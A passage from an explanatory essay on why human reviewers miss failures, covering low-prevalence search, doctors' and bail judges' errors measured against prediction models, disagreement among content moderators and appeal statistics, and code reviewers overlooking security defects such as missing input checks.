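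Evidence suggests that quitting the search early does not explain every miss. In the experiments in *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people looked for a common target and a rare one at the same time. They missed the rare one more often, although quitting early should have affected both equally. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* reaches a similar conclusion for displays that keep changing. Some misses in laboratory tasks are also slips. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people who nearly always have to answer "absent" sometimes press that button out of habit, and many catch the mistake if they can correct their last answer.

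In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) propose a different cause, wandering attention. They had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and concluded that it was the main reason people missed the rare ones. In the noisy-judge model, rarity would then raise *q*, the chance of a lapse, and so lower the catch rate for even the most flagrant failures. But wandering attention, like early quitting, should affect common and rare targets in the same search equally, so it cannot explain the results from searches that mix the two. People probably miss rare targets for more than one reason, in proportions that vary with the task.

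*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the effect in radiologists, airport security officers and drivers watching for hazards, not only in laboratory volunteers. The best clinical test is by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal breast screening workflow, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%. The images were the same both times, so fainter signs of cancer cannot explain the extra misses. The conditions also differed in other ways, though, since radiologists may take more care in a study than on an ordinary working day.

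The evidence from airports is harder to interpret. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* mentions baggage screeners missing as many as 95% of targets. That figure comes from undercover tests in which testers tried to get forbidden items through, so rarity cannot explain all the misses. More data come from a mobile game in which players act as baggage screeners looking for 78 illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The players were not professionals, and some of the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise.

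Most remedies have not worked. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven that Wolfe and colleagues tried in 2007, including making people slow down and having two people search together. The only one that helped was interrupting the ordinary work with bursts of trials in which targets were common and people got feedback on their answers. It also produced more false alarms, as expected if the bursts mainly lowered people's cutoff for reporting a target.

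Other researchers have tried paying people more for finding the rare targets. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that this improved both speed and accuracy on them, although prevalence still influenced people more than reward did. Another approach is to plant known cancers among the cases, but in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* this did not raise the catch rate above what two people reading every case achieved. That is a demanding comparison, because a second reader roughly doubles the work.

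### Heart attacks in the emergency department

Doctors in emergency departments decide which patients to test for a blocked heart artery. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, trained a model to predict each patient's risk from information available at the time of the visit, and compared its predictions with the doctors' choices. The doctors tested many patients with low predicted risk, who gained nothing from the tests. The doctors also failed to test many patients with high predicted risk, some of whom went on to have serious heart problems or die.

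Comparisons like this are subject to the selective labels problem. A hospital has test results only for the patients whom doctors chose to test. Doctors also see things the model doesn't, such as how ill someone looks. If they use this knowledge well, untested patients will be at lower risk than tested patients with similar records. A model trained on the tested patients will then overestimate the risk of the untested ones, and what looks like a doctor's miss could be good judgement.

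The problem is small for over-testing, because the results of those tests are known. Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked at what happened afterwards to patients whom the doctors did not test. If the doctors had correctly recognised these patients as safe, few should have come to harm. But a later heart attack does not prove that a test would have helped, since the patient might have been too frail for treatment.

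Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore also compared patients across shifts, because staff on some shifts test more readily than on others. Which shift a patient arrives on is largely a matter of chance, so patients on different shifts should be similar, even in ways the records do not capture. High-risk patients did better when they arrived on shifts where staff tested more, which is hard to explain if the only patients doctors left untested were those who would not benefit.

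Money or fear of lawsuits might explain why doctors test too many people, but neither easily explains why the same doctors also test too few of those at highest risk. Raising or lowering the cutoff for testing would not correct both errors. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found signs that the doctors gave too much weight to symptoms typical of a heart attack, such as chest pain, and judged risk too simply. A doctor could therefore read all of a patient's warning signs and still think the patient was safe because the combination was unusual.

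### Bail judges and the riskiest defendants

State law required New York City judges to base pretrial release decisions only on whether the defendant would return to court. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a model on the age, current charge and criminal record of defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013, and tested it on cases left out of its training data. The judges released more than 90% of the defendants the model ranked as safest. They also released 48.5% of the 1% it ranked as riskiest, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear in court. In national data on felony defendants in 40 large counties, judges released 52.5% of the riskiest 1%, and 76.6% of those released failed to appear or were arrested again.

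The noisy-judge formula gives a rough measure of how weakly the judges' decisions followed the model's ranking. If the judges released 90% to 95% of the safest New York defendants, the safest and the riskiest were only about 1.3 to 1.7 times *s* apart. For an umpire, that is a difference of two to three inches in the pitch's location. Part of this *s* comes from some judges being stricter than others.

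Kleinberg and colleagues point out that these results contradict the common expectation that extreme cases are easier to judge. Research on schools, for example, had found that principals could pick out the best and worst teachers but struggled to rank those in between. The judges were consistent with low-risk defendants and least consistent with high-risk ones. They usually jailed some high-risk defendants but treated others with the same predicted risk as if they were safe.

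Releasing a high-risk defendant is not necessarily a mistake. Nearly 44% of the riskiest defendants whom judges released came to court, and a judge who is very reluctant to jail people might knowingly accept the risk. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore compared lenient judges with strict ones. Cases went to judges more or less at random within a given courthouse and period, so the judges saw similar defendants. If the strict judges differed only in jailing people at a lower level of risk, the additional people they jailed should have been the riskiest of those whom the lenient judges released.

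Most of the additional defendants whom stricter judges jailed were not among the riskiest. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next most lenient fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. The second group could have taken all its additional detainees from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third came from there. Its additional detentions reduced missed court appearances by 9.9%, whereas jailing the same number of people in order of predicted risk would have reduced them by 20.1%.

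This comparison largely avoids the selective labels problem, because it only requires jailing people whom lenient judges released, and we know whether those people came to court. But it assumes that lenient judges are no better than strict ones at spotting hidden risks. To check this, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model only on people released by the lenient judges, and it predicted the behaviour of those released by stricter judges about equally well.

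Releasing people whom the judges jailed is harder to evaluate, since nobody knows how those people would have behaved if released. Kleinberg and colleagues first assumed that they would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. On that assumption, ranking everyone by predicted risk would have cut missed appearances by 24.7% without jailing more people. When they instead made the assumption least favourable to the model, that everyone whom the most lenient judges jailed would have failed to appear, the reduction shrank to about 14%. Information that the judges had and the model lacked could therefore explain much of the estimated gain, but not all of it.

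### What the judges might have known

A judge sees the defendant in person, hears the lawyers and may know about a job or a family. To find out whether this helped, Kleinberg and colleagues built a second model that predicted what judges would decide from the recorded facts alone. It contained no information about how defendants had behaved. The model still did better than the judges. For the same number of extra detentions, it would have reduced missed appearances by 13.4%, compared with the judges' 9.9%. Models of individual judges also beat the actual decisions, so the advantage did not come only from averaging many people's opinions. The judges should have beaten the model if the extra information they had in court was useful, so on the whole that information seems to have made them less accurate.

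Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, takes the objection further by allowing each judge to have different priorities and any amount of private knowledge. A judge who predicts accurately and applies one cutoff will release people whose average risk is below the cutoff and jail people whose average risk is above it. The judge has therefore made a mistake if the people released failed to appear in court more often than the people jailed could have.

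Lenient judges' cases put an upper limit on the share of jailed defendants who would have failed to appear. Imagine that a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and 18 fail to appear. Even if all ten jailed defendants would also have failed, the total would be 28. A strict judge with 100 similar defendants releases 60, and 9 fail to appear. At most 19 of the 40 jailed defendants (28 minus 9), or 47.5%, would then have failed. If 56% of a high-risk group among the 60 released failed to appear, the strict judge was wrong about which group was riskier.

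Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, report that at least 20% of the 25 judges with the most cases made systematic mistakes. These judges made mistakes at both ends of the risk scale because they responded too little to the difference between low-risk and high-risk defendants. The 20% figure is a minimum, so the other judges did not necessarily predict well. It covers only decisions made before New York changed its bail rules in 2019.

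The test depends on the assumption that some recorded facts affect a judge's predictions but not how much the judge minds jailing someone. Rambachan and Ludwig tried several versions, including one that allowed judges to be more lenient towards the young. But if a judge spares people because of family circumstances that the data do not record, and those people are also more likely to miss court, the test could misclassify mercy as a bad prediction.

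Some judges do seem to know useful things. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation. When they overruled it, 90% of the judges made worse decisions than the algorithm would have, and the other 10% made better ones. Rambachan also found that using an algorithm only at the extremes of risk, for the judges who made mistakes there, never made outcomes worse under the assumptions he tested. Replacing judges' decisions at all levels of risk could make outcomes worse, depending on how one weighs missed appearances against time in jail. The argument for overruling judges is therefore strongest at the extremes of risk, which the common belief treats as easy cases.

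It is unclear whether the riskiest defendants were flagrant cases. An earlier failure to appear is one of the strongest predictors, and judges could see it in the defendant's record. But Kleinberg and colleagues also ranked defendants with a simpler statistical formula, and only 30.6% of the cases that either method put in the riskiest 1% were on both lists. Many high-risk defendants may therefore have had no single obvious sign of risk, only a combination of facts that is hard to weigh without a calculation. The riskiest 1% also accounted for less than 4% of all missed appearances, so most would have remained even if judges had handled that group perfectly.

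### Telling an overlooked sign from a faint one

Changing the overseer's situation while keeping the item the same is one way to tell these misses from subtle failures. Radiologists with a broader task hardly ever missed the breast mass, and those who expected cancer in half the cases missed far fewer of the same tumours. But the chest specialists in Robinson and colleagues' study missed more than half of the faint nodules, even though they were looking for nodules and nearly half of the X-rays had one.

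For doctors and judges, the comparable change is to combine the same facts more consistently. The imitation judge had less information than the real judges but used it better. In a 1981 Philadelphia experiment, which Kleinberg and colleagues revisit, eight of 16 judges received guidelines based on statistical predictions. They released more of the lowest-risk defendants and fewer of the highest-risk ones than before. This suggests that they had not been ignoring risk on purpose, although people sometimes follow bad advice as readily as good.

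Each kind of miss needs a different remedy. Sharper images help radiologists find faint nodules but would have done little for those who looked straight at the gorilla and missed it. A broader instruction might have helped them. Showing people failures more often, with feedback, can lower a cutoff that has drifted too high, but it also causes more false alarms. Judges who misjudge risk may need a calculated score, because another look at the defendant would give them more of the information they were already misusing.

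## Content moderators and borderline posts

A content moderator's decision about whether a post breaks a site's rules is checked against another person's reading of the same rule, and informed people read many posts differently. No later event shows who was right, whereas a heart attack or a missed court date can eventually show that a doctor or a judge misjudged the risk. Most of the hard cases in moderation are therefore borderline, unlike the hard chest X-rays, which showed nodules that were definitely there.

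### How a post is checked

A post usually reaches a moderator after a user reports it or a classifier flags it. A classifier is software that scores how likely a post is to break a rule. On Reddit, where volunteers moderate communities, these posts wait in a queue until a moderator approves or removes them. On large commercial platforms, software often acts alone. TikTok's systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review in the second half of 2025, according to Global Dating Insights. Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026) puts the company's moderation staff for the EU at 3,738, down from 6,354 in October 2024.

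A second moderator may review the decision, or the user may appeal. The company can also audit a sample of decisions by comparing them with the answers of the team that writes the policy. Only an audit is likely to find errors that nobody complained about, but it relies on the policy team being right.

On Reddit, second reviews depend largely on moderators noticing their own doubts. For *Venire*, Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight moderators, most of whom thought disagreements were rare. One admitted that moderators hardly ever learn what their colleagues have decided. In two earlier audits, pairs of moderators disagreed on 13% and 23% of comments. When moderators judged comments their communities had already dealt with, they disagreed with the original decision 26% and 28% of the time.

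### Agreement at different toxicity scores

In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) measured how raters' agreement changes with a classifier's score. The classifier, Perspective, comes from Google's Jigsaw unit and scores comments from 0 to 1 for how likely readers are to find them toxic (including insults, threats and hateful remarks). In a pilot, 200 people rated 800 comments, 80 from each tenth of the scale, with five people rating each comment.

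| Perspective score | Overall verdict | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | Not toxic | 90% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | Not toxic | 81.8% |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | Not toxic | 80% |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | Not toxic | 76.4% |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | Not toxic | 71.4% |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | Not toxic | 65.2% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | Not toxic | 68.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | Toxic | 65.2% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | Toxic | 76.4% |
| 0.9 to 1 | Toxic | 80% |

Agreement was lowest around the scores where the overall verdict changed, as the noisy-judge model predicts.

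In the main survey, 17,280 people rated the toxicity of 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan on a five-point scale. All five raters agreed exactly on only 15% of the comments. That figure overstates everyday disagreement, because half the comments came from the three bands between 0.5 and 0.8. Exact matches are also rare on a five-point scale. When Koshy and colleagues reduced the ratings to toxic or not toxic, at least four of the five raters agreed on 70% of the comments.

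A high Perspective score did not reliably identify a clear violation. In the main survey, only about half of the comments in the top band had a median rating of "moderately toxic" or worse. Perspective gave "holy shit, you are perfect!" a score of 0.83, though every rater found it harmless. Kumar and colleagues examined 100 comments that Perspective scored far higher than the raters did, and 82% contained profanity that the raters did not mind. Of 100 comments that it scored far lower, 39% attacked minorities, women or LGBTQ+ people. The ambiguous middle of a classifier's scale is therefore not the same as the set of posts that people dispute. Kumar and colleagues avoided the most egregious posts, so their data cannot show how well people agree on flagrant abuse.

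### Careless error or real difference

Two raters may disagree because one of them misread the post or pressed the wrong button. They may also disagree because they hold different values or understand the policy differently. Better instructions and more care would reduce the first kind of disagreement but might do little about the second.

Information about the raters helps to distinguish random slips from real differences in judgment. Holding other traits constant, Kumar and colleagues found that the odds of rating a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ people as for others. They were 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of toxic content, and 1.84 times as high for people who considered religion very important as for those who considered it unimportant. For people who had seen others targeted, the odds were 0.78 times as high. Random slips would not vary with religion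 and personal experience like this.

A more direct method is to ask the same person twice. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) did this with Civil Comments, a set of 1.8 million comments that Jigsaw released with several ratings each. It includes 100,696 repeat ratings, in which someone rated the same comment again. The researchers wanted to find each rater's primary label, the verdict that person would give most often if they judged the comment many times without remembering their earlier answers.

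Suppose that a verdict differs from the rater's primary label with probability *f*. Raters contradict themselves when exactly one of their two verdicts differs from it, so the rate of self-contradiction is *r* = 2*f*(1 − *f*). Solving for *f* gives

*f* = (1 − √(1 − 2*r*))/2.

For comments that 55% to 60% of raters called toxic, *r* was 29.1%, which makes *f* about 18%.

The next step is to remove this noise from the raters' votes. If a share *t* of raters have "toxic" as their primary label, the share who actually vote "toxic" is *p* = *t*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *t*)*f*. Rearranging gives

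*t* = (*p* − *f*)/(1 − 2*f*).

If six out of ten raters call a comment toxic, removing the noise in their ratings changes the 60–40 split to roughly 65–35, so most of the raters in the minority really do hold that view.

Gordon and colleagues then scored classifiers against these individual views instead of the majority verdict. One popular design had a 97.3% chance of scoring a toxic comment above a non-toxic one when the majority decided which was which. Against individual views, this figure fell to 72.6%, and the classifier's catch rate fell from 82.7% to 49.9%. The drop came mostly from disagreement among raters. Even a hypothetical classifier that always gave the majority's verdict would score 73.4% and have a catch rate of 49.4%, because many "toxic" verdicts come from people who are outvoted. If the task were instead to identify which meaning a word has in a sentence, such a classifier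 would agree with individual raters 99.7% of the time.

The balance between noise and stable disagreement varies with the task. When people rated web pages for adult content, *f* was only about 5%, but a classifier that always gave the majority's answer would match just 79.5% of individual views, and nearly all of the mismatches reflected stable disagreement.

But repeat ratings cannot show why a view is stable. Someone who misunderstands a rule or does not recognise a slur will give the same wrong answer twice. To find such mistakes, researchers would need to ask raters for their reasons, or check whether they change their verdicts after seeing the rule or the rest of the conversation. Raters who remember their first answer may also seem more consistent than they are. Gordon and colleagues checked their method on 577 comments that some people had rated at least three times. The method moved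 a classifier's measured accuracy only 27.4% of the way from the uncorrected figure to the figure based on each rater's most common verdict.

A majority vote is a doubtful reference answer for disputed posts. A small panel's majority can differ by chance from that of a larger group, and the majority also depends on whom the researchers ask. *Jury Learning* lets the people who run a classifier choose whose views count, and in a trial their choices changed 14% of its verdicts. The minority may also be better informed. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) points out that members of a targeted group may understand a comment's context better than other raters.

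A platform still has to leave each post up or take it down, and following the majority of raters would satisfy the most people. But if its moderators are supposed to apply a written policy, the right answer depends on what the policy means, which a majority vote of untrained raters doesn't settle.

### When clear violations become rare

Software that removes the worst posts changes what moderators see, which may move their cutoffs for what counts as a violation. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 students 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue and asked whether each was blue. For one group, half the dots came from the blue half of the range throughout. For the other, this share fell in steps from 50% to 6% after the first 200 dots. The second group began to call some dots blue that they had earlier called not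 blue, mostly dots near the middle of the range. The first group's judgements stayed the same.

The effect persisted when Levari and colleagues warned students that blue dots would become rarer, and when they told students to stay consistent. Offering $10 to each of the five most consistent students reduced the effect but did not remove it. When blue dots became more common instead, students became less willing to call a dot blue.

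The same thing happened with more complex judgements. Students who saw fewer threatening faces began to see milder ones as threats. In the experiment closest to moderation, 84 students acted as members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 research proposals. For half of them, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%. These students then rejected more of the ambiguous proposals, such as one to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them the plant relieves itching.

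Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) contrast this with the prevalence effect on misses, which shifts the cutoff the other way. Which effect occurs may depend on whether people are told after each answer if they were right, according to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of people looking for cancerous blood cells. Levari and colleagues could not give such feedback because they regarded their questions as having no objectively correct answers. Moderators also seldom find out whether a decision was right.

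Moderators whose queue no longer contains flagrant posts may therefore start to remove milder ones, even though the policy has not changed. They might also conclude that abuse is as common as ever. Both predictions are guesses based on experiments with students, who had no written rules to follow. The dot experiments also made mildly blue dots rare along with the very blue ones, whereas software that removes only the worst posts leaves milder violations in the queue.

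When software handles the easier comments, the moderators' queue becomes harder even if no moderator's cutoff changes. Across all ten score bands in Kumar and colleagues' pilot, agreement averaged about 75%. If software settled every comment that scored below 0.5 or above 0.8, agreement on the rest would average about 66%. A manager comparing the two figures might mistake the drop for carelessness among the moderators.

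### Panels for disputed posts

Some teams ask several moderators to vote on difficult posts, but volunteers do not have time to do this for every post. Koshy and colleagues built Venire to choose which posts need a panel. It uses a model trained on past decisions to predict how each member of a team would vote. Venire recommends a panel if the predictions show a majority of less than 70% of the team, or if they show at least 80% of the team disagreeing with the verdict a moderator has just entered. Moderators can also start a panel themselves, and they cannot see others' votes until they have cast their own.

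Koshy and colleagues first tested ways of choosing which comments to send to a panel, using a simulation based on ratings from Kumar and colleagues. One of a comment's five raters made the initial decision. If the comment went to a panel, a second rater voted, followed by a third if the first two disagreed. They judged each method by how often the outcome matched the majority of all five raters.

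The best method was to call a panel when the first verdict conflicted with the model's predicted majority. Using panels on just over 30% of comments worked almost as well as using them on all comments. In a second test, 34 paid participants applied a real Reddit community's rule against rudeness and hostility, and about 60% of comments needed a panel.

Sending the most disputed comments to panels barely improved consistency. When moderators are split almost evenly, extra votes are nearly as likely to move the outcome away from the wider majority as towards it. Panels are more useful for correcting a moderator whose verdict most colleagues would reject. Discussing an evenly split post may still be worthwhile, because it can reveal that the team needs a clearer rule.

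Participants in the second test also had trouble recognising borderline cases. They had to predict whether at least five of six other people would give the same verdict on a comment. They were right 62% of the time, as was the model. The published results imply that about 39% of the comments were disputed by this standard, so someone who always predicted agreement would have been right about 61% of the time. Participants identified only 40% of the disputed comments. A team that relies on moderators to ask for help with borderline posts would probably overlook many of them.

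Six Reddit moderators then tried Venire on real comments in a practice queue. All six started panels when they were unsure, and five also considered starting one when the model's prediction differed from their own verdict. This suggests that moderators would use the system much as intended, but a practice session cannot show whether it makes a working team more consistent. The simulations measured success by the majority's verdict, which is least trustworthy on the posts that divide people most.

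### Appeals and reported accuracy

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users the right to challenge platforms' moderation decisions. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed. Yet TikTok (2025) reported a 99.2% accuracy rate for the first half of 2025.

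Both kinds of figure can be true because people are more likely to appeal decisions that are wrong. Suppose a platform makes 1,000 decisions and 20 are wrong. If users appeal half of the wrong decisions and 2% of the right ones, the platform receives about 30 appeals and should reverse ten of them. Its reversal rate would then be about a third, even though 98% of its decisions were right.

Accuracy figures can also leave out the violations a system misses. TikTok reported that later checks confirmed 97.6% of its automated decisions in the second half of 2025, according to Global Dating Insights. That figure covers only posts the software acted on, so it does not measure what share of violating posts the software caught.

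Users can also take a dispute to an independent body such as Appeals Centre Europe, whose *Transparency Report* (2026) covers its decisions on whether platforms had followed their own policies. In the year to March 2026, the centre reviewed the content in 2,907 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 59% of them. The rate was 52% for posts platforms had removed and 63% for posts they had left up. In another 7,378 cases, the platform did not provide the content and the centre decided for the user by default. If those cases counted as reversals, the overall rate would be 88%.

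Some of the reversals corrected clear mistakes. For example, Meta had removed a photographer's nude picture from Facebook even though the photographer had blurred the nipples, as Meta's rules require. But for a borderline post, a reversal may show only that the second reader disagreed with the first. Reddit moderators differed from their communities' original decisions about a quarter of the time, so giving each appeal to a different moderator could by itself produce a reversal rate not far below 30%.

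Reversal rates are not a sound basis for comparing policies or platforms. Appeals Centre Europe overturned 70% of decisions to leave up posts that users had reported as hate speech, and 45% of decisions to remove posts as hate speech. This difference might mean that platforms are too lenient, or only that people who report hate speech choose stronger cases to appeal. If appealing is difficult, only the most determined users will do it, and their cases may not be typical. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that the Commission has made a preliminary finding that Meta did not give users a compliant way to challenge decisions. To measure accuracy, a platform would need to draw a random sample of all its posts, including those that nobody reported, and have people judge them without seeing the original decision.

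## Code reviewers and hidden defects

In code review, another programmer reads a change before it becomes part of a program and either approves it or asks for corrections. Informed people can disagree about whether a rude post breaks a rule, but the failures that matter most in code, such as letting strangers read a company's database, are usually hard to notice and clearly wrong once found.

### What a reviewer sees

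A programmer usually submits a change as a pull request. The reviewer reads it as a diff, which shows added lines in green and deleted lines in red, with a little of the surrounding code. The rest of the program may run to millions of lines. The reviewer can open any of it but has to know where to look.

Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, cites research at Microsoft in which reviewers had the most difficulty understanding a change in its context. Farrag also searched 92,042 review comments on changes that AI agents had written and found that 6.5% of the comments named existing code outside the change. The true share is higher because the search missed many such references, but reviewers probably write mostly about the changed lines.

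Some defects leave no sign in the code itself. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), a test of AI reviewers, includes a function that calls for aircraft maintenance only when a plane has passed its limits for both flying hours and flight cycles, although the rule requires maintenance after either limit is passed. A reviewer who does not know the rule cannot tell that the code is wrong. The AI reviewers' catch rates on functions like this ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on how much the code revealed about the rule.

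### A familiar pattern and a missing check

A common weakness in web software is that a program uses what someone types without first checking that it is safe. Suppose a program looks up an employee by pasting the typed ID into a database query:

`"SELECT * FROM employees WHERE id = '" + id + "'"`

An attacker can type `' OR '1'='1` instead of an ID. The first quotation mark closes the ID, and the database treats the rest as a condition that is true of every employee, so it returns all the records. This attack is called SQL injection. Programmers learn about it from textbooks, and they can recognise code that allows it because the query is joined to something a user typed.

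Now suppose a program subtracts the days of leave an employee requests from the days that remain:

`remaining = remaining - requested`

An employee who requests −5 days gains five, because nothing before this line rejects negative numbers. The line works for every sensible request, and since the defect is a missing check, no line in the diff looks wrong. To notice it, a reviewer has to imagine what a careless or dishonest user might enter.

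In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) compared these two kinds of flaw. They had 146 people, most of them working programmers, review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays. Eighty participants reviewed a version open to SQL injection. The other 66 reviewed a version that used a number without checking its limits, so a negative value would benefit the user. The researchers did not mention security beforehand.

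Of the 80 reviewers whose code contained the injection flaw, 52 (65%) found it, but of the 66 whose code was missing a check, only 14 (21%) noticed. The catch rate was about three times as high for the injection flaw. Braz and colleagues call that flaw seven times more likely to be found, but their figure is a ratio of odds. The two groups seem to have been equally careful, because both versions of the code also contained the same ordinary bug, and similar shares found it (49% and 56%).

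The researchers then told participants that the code had a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again. Thirteen of the 28 who had missed the injection flaw now found it, so they could recognise it once they were thinking about security. Seven of the 52 who had missed the absent check now found it. The other 45, out of the 66 people whose code lacked the check, never found it, even when they knew something was wrong. Eight said they had taken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability.

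At these catch rates, a group of three randomly chosen reviewers would have at least a 90% chance of finding the injection flaw, but a group would need ten reviewers to have the same chance of finding the missing check. A team might need even more, because colleagues probably share habits and training.

### Telling reviewers to look for security problems

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested how much instructions help reviewers. They had 150 people review 160 lines of website registration code that had two flaws. The code wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file when a database error occurred. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly. Two security engineers who tried the task found both flaws.

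| Instructions | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| None about security | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

A single instruction made a large difference, much as a broader task did for the radiologists who had been missing a breast mass. The only reviewer who noticed the logged password without the instruction worked at a bank that warns its staff about logging sensitive data. Others said they had been concentrating on concerns such as structure and readability.

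The checklists added no significant benefit, although both had items that pointed to the two flaws. With around 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest one. It is also unclear whether the instruction would keep working, because participants did only one review, straight after reading it. A reviewer who sees the same reminder on every pull request may stop noticing it.

Even with the instruction, about half of the reviewers missed the logged password and about two in five missed MD5. Most of those who missed MD5 said they lacked the knowledge or experience. A reviewer who knows that MD5 is broken can spot the problem from its name in the code, but to anyone else it looks like a normal choice. Whether a flaw is flagrant can therefore depend on what the reviewer knows, as it did when trained and untrained readers looked for lung nodules.

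Asking reviewers to look for security problems may also produce more false alarms. In a 2013 experiment that Braz and colleagues cite, 30 hired developers searched a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. The noisy-judge model predicts this pattern if reviewers differ mainly in their cutoffs, although some may have worked harder and reported more of both.

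### Visible defects and severe ones

Experiments use only a few flaws, so it helps to compare many kinds in real projects. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) compares 516 reviews in which someone caught a security defect with 374 in which reviewers missed one. All the reviews come from Chromium OS, the open-source version of Google's laptop operating system. The table shows six of the paper's 15 defect categories.

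| Type of defect | Reviews that caught one | Reviews that missed one |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release a resource properly | 71 | 4 |
| Incorrect calculation | 65 | 17 |
| Missing or faulty input check | 9 | 72 |
| Faulty access control | 8 | 58 |
| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 |

These numbers are not catch rates. Paul and colleagues found the successful reviews by searching comments for security terms, and the unsuccessful ones by tracing later bug reports back to the changes responsible. Neither group includes defects that nobody ever discovered. But the contrasts between categories are so large that the different search methods are unlikely to explain them all.

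Paul and colleagues concluded that reviewers tend to catch defects they can recognise from a few lines and miss those they could find only by running the code or understanding more of the program. Omissions are not always hard to see. Reviewers seldom missed a failure to release a resource, such as a block of memory. A likely reason is that seeing the line that claims the resource reminds them to look for the line that releases it, while nothing similar reminds them to look for a missing permission check.

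How easily reviewers catch a defect is a poor guide to how much harm it can do. SQL injection can expose a whole database, and most reviewers in the 2021 experiment found it. Faulty access control can be just as damaging, but most of the Chromium OS cases got through review. A misspelt code comment is easy to see and harmless.

Reviewers spend much of their effort on minor matters. Earlier research that Farrag summarises found that most defects caught in review affect how easy the code is to understand and change, rather than what the program does. Braz and colleagues cite a finding that only about 1% of review comments in the Chromium project concerned possible security flaws.

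These proportions alone do not show that reviewers overlook severe defects. Programmers usually check that their code works before they submit it, so changes may contain more untidy code than dangerous code. The experiments with planted flaws are stronger evidence because the severe flaw was known to be present, and some reviewers missed it while thinking about readability.

An early AI reviewer had the same weakness more severely. *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2025) tested a preview version of Copilot's reviewer on seven collections of code with hundreds of documented vulnerabilities. The reviewer made fewer than 20 comments, mostly about spelling and style, and detected no SQL injection. In one project designed to teach programmers about security, it went through 1,011 files and reported only one typing error. The test was harsh, since few human reviewers could properly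 review a thousand files submitted as one change.

AI reviewers have improved greatly since then. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), they accepted about 1% of buggy programs on a set of benchmark tasks. They also rejected 14% to 16% of correct programs when they had to explain their verdicts. If one program in ten were buggy, more than half of their rejections would be false alarms, and a person would have to sort these from the real defects.

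### Tests, tools and smaller changes

Running a program can expose a defect that reviewers miss when they read the code. A test that requests −5 days of leave would reveal the missing check. But whoever writes the test has to think of a negative request, which most reviewers failed to do. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study of coding agents, the silent defects got through because the automatic checks did not cover them.

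A written specification can help with this, because a tester can check its rules one at a time. The aircraft function would fail as soon as someone tested a plane that had passed only one of its two limits. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, reports that AI-written tests often run and pass but are worse at detecting faults than human-written ones. Some of its evidence comes from companies that sell checking tools.

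Static analysers, which scan code for known patterns without running it, are best at finding the defects that reviewers also find most easily. A simple text search can find a call to a dangerous function, and Amro and Alalfi note that traditional analysers routinely catch queries built by joining text. These tools save reviewers time and catch such defects when reviewers overlook them. They are less useful for finding a missing check when the need for it depends on the program's purpose.

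Smaller changes may help too. In Paul and colleagues' data, reviewers were more likely to miss a security defect when a change touched more directories. Reviewers who had done more reviews in the past were also more likely to miss one. Experienced reviewers may get harder changes or have less time for each, so this does not show that experience makes people worse at reviewing.

### People reviewing AI-written code

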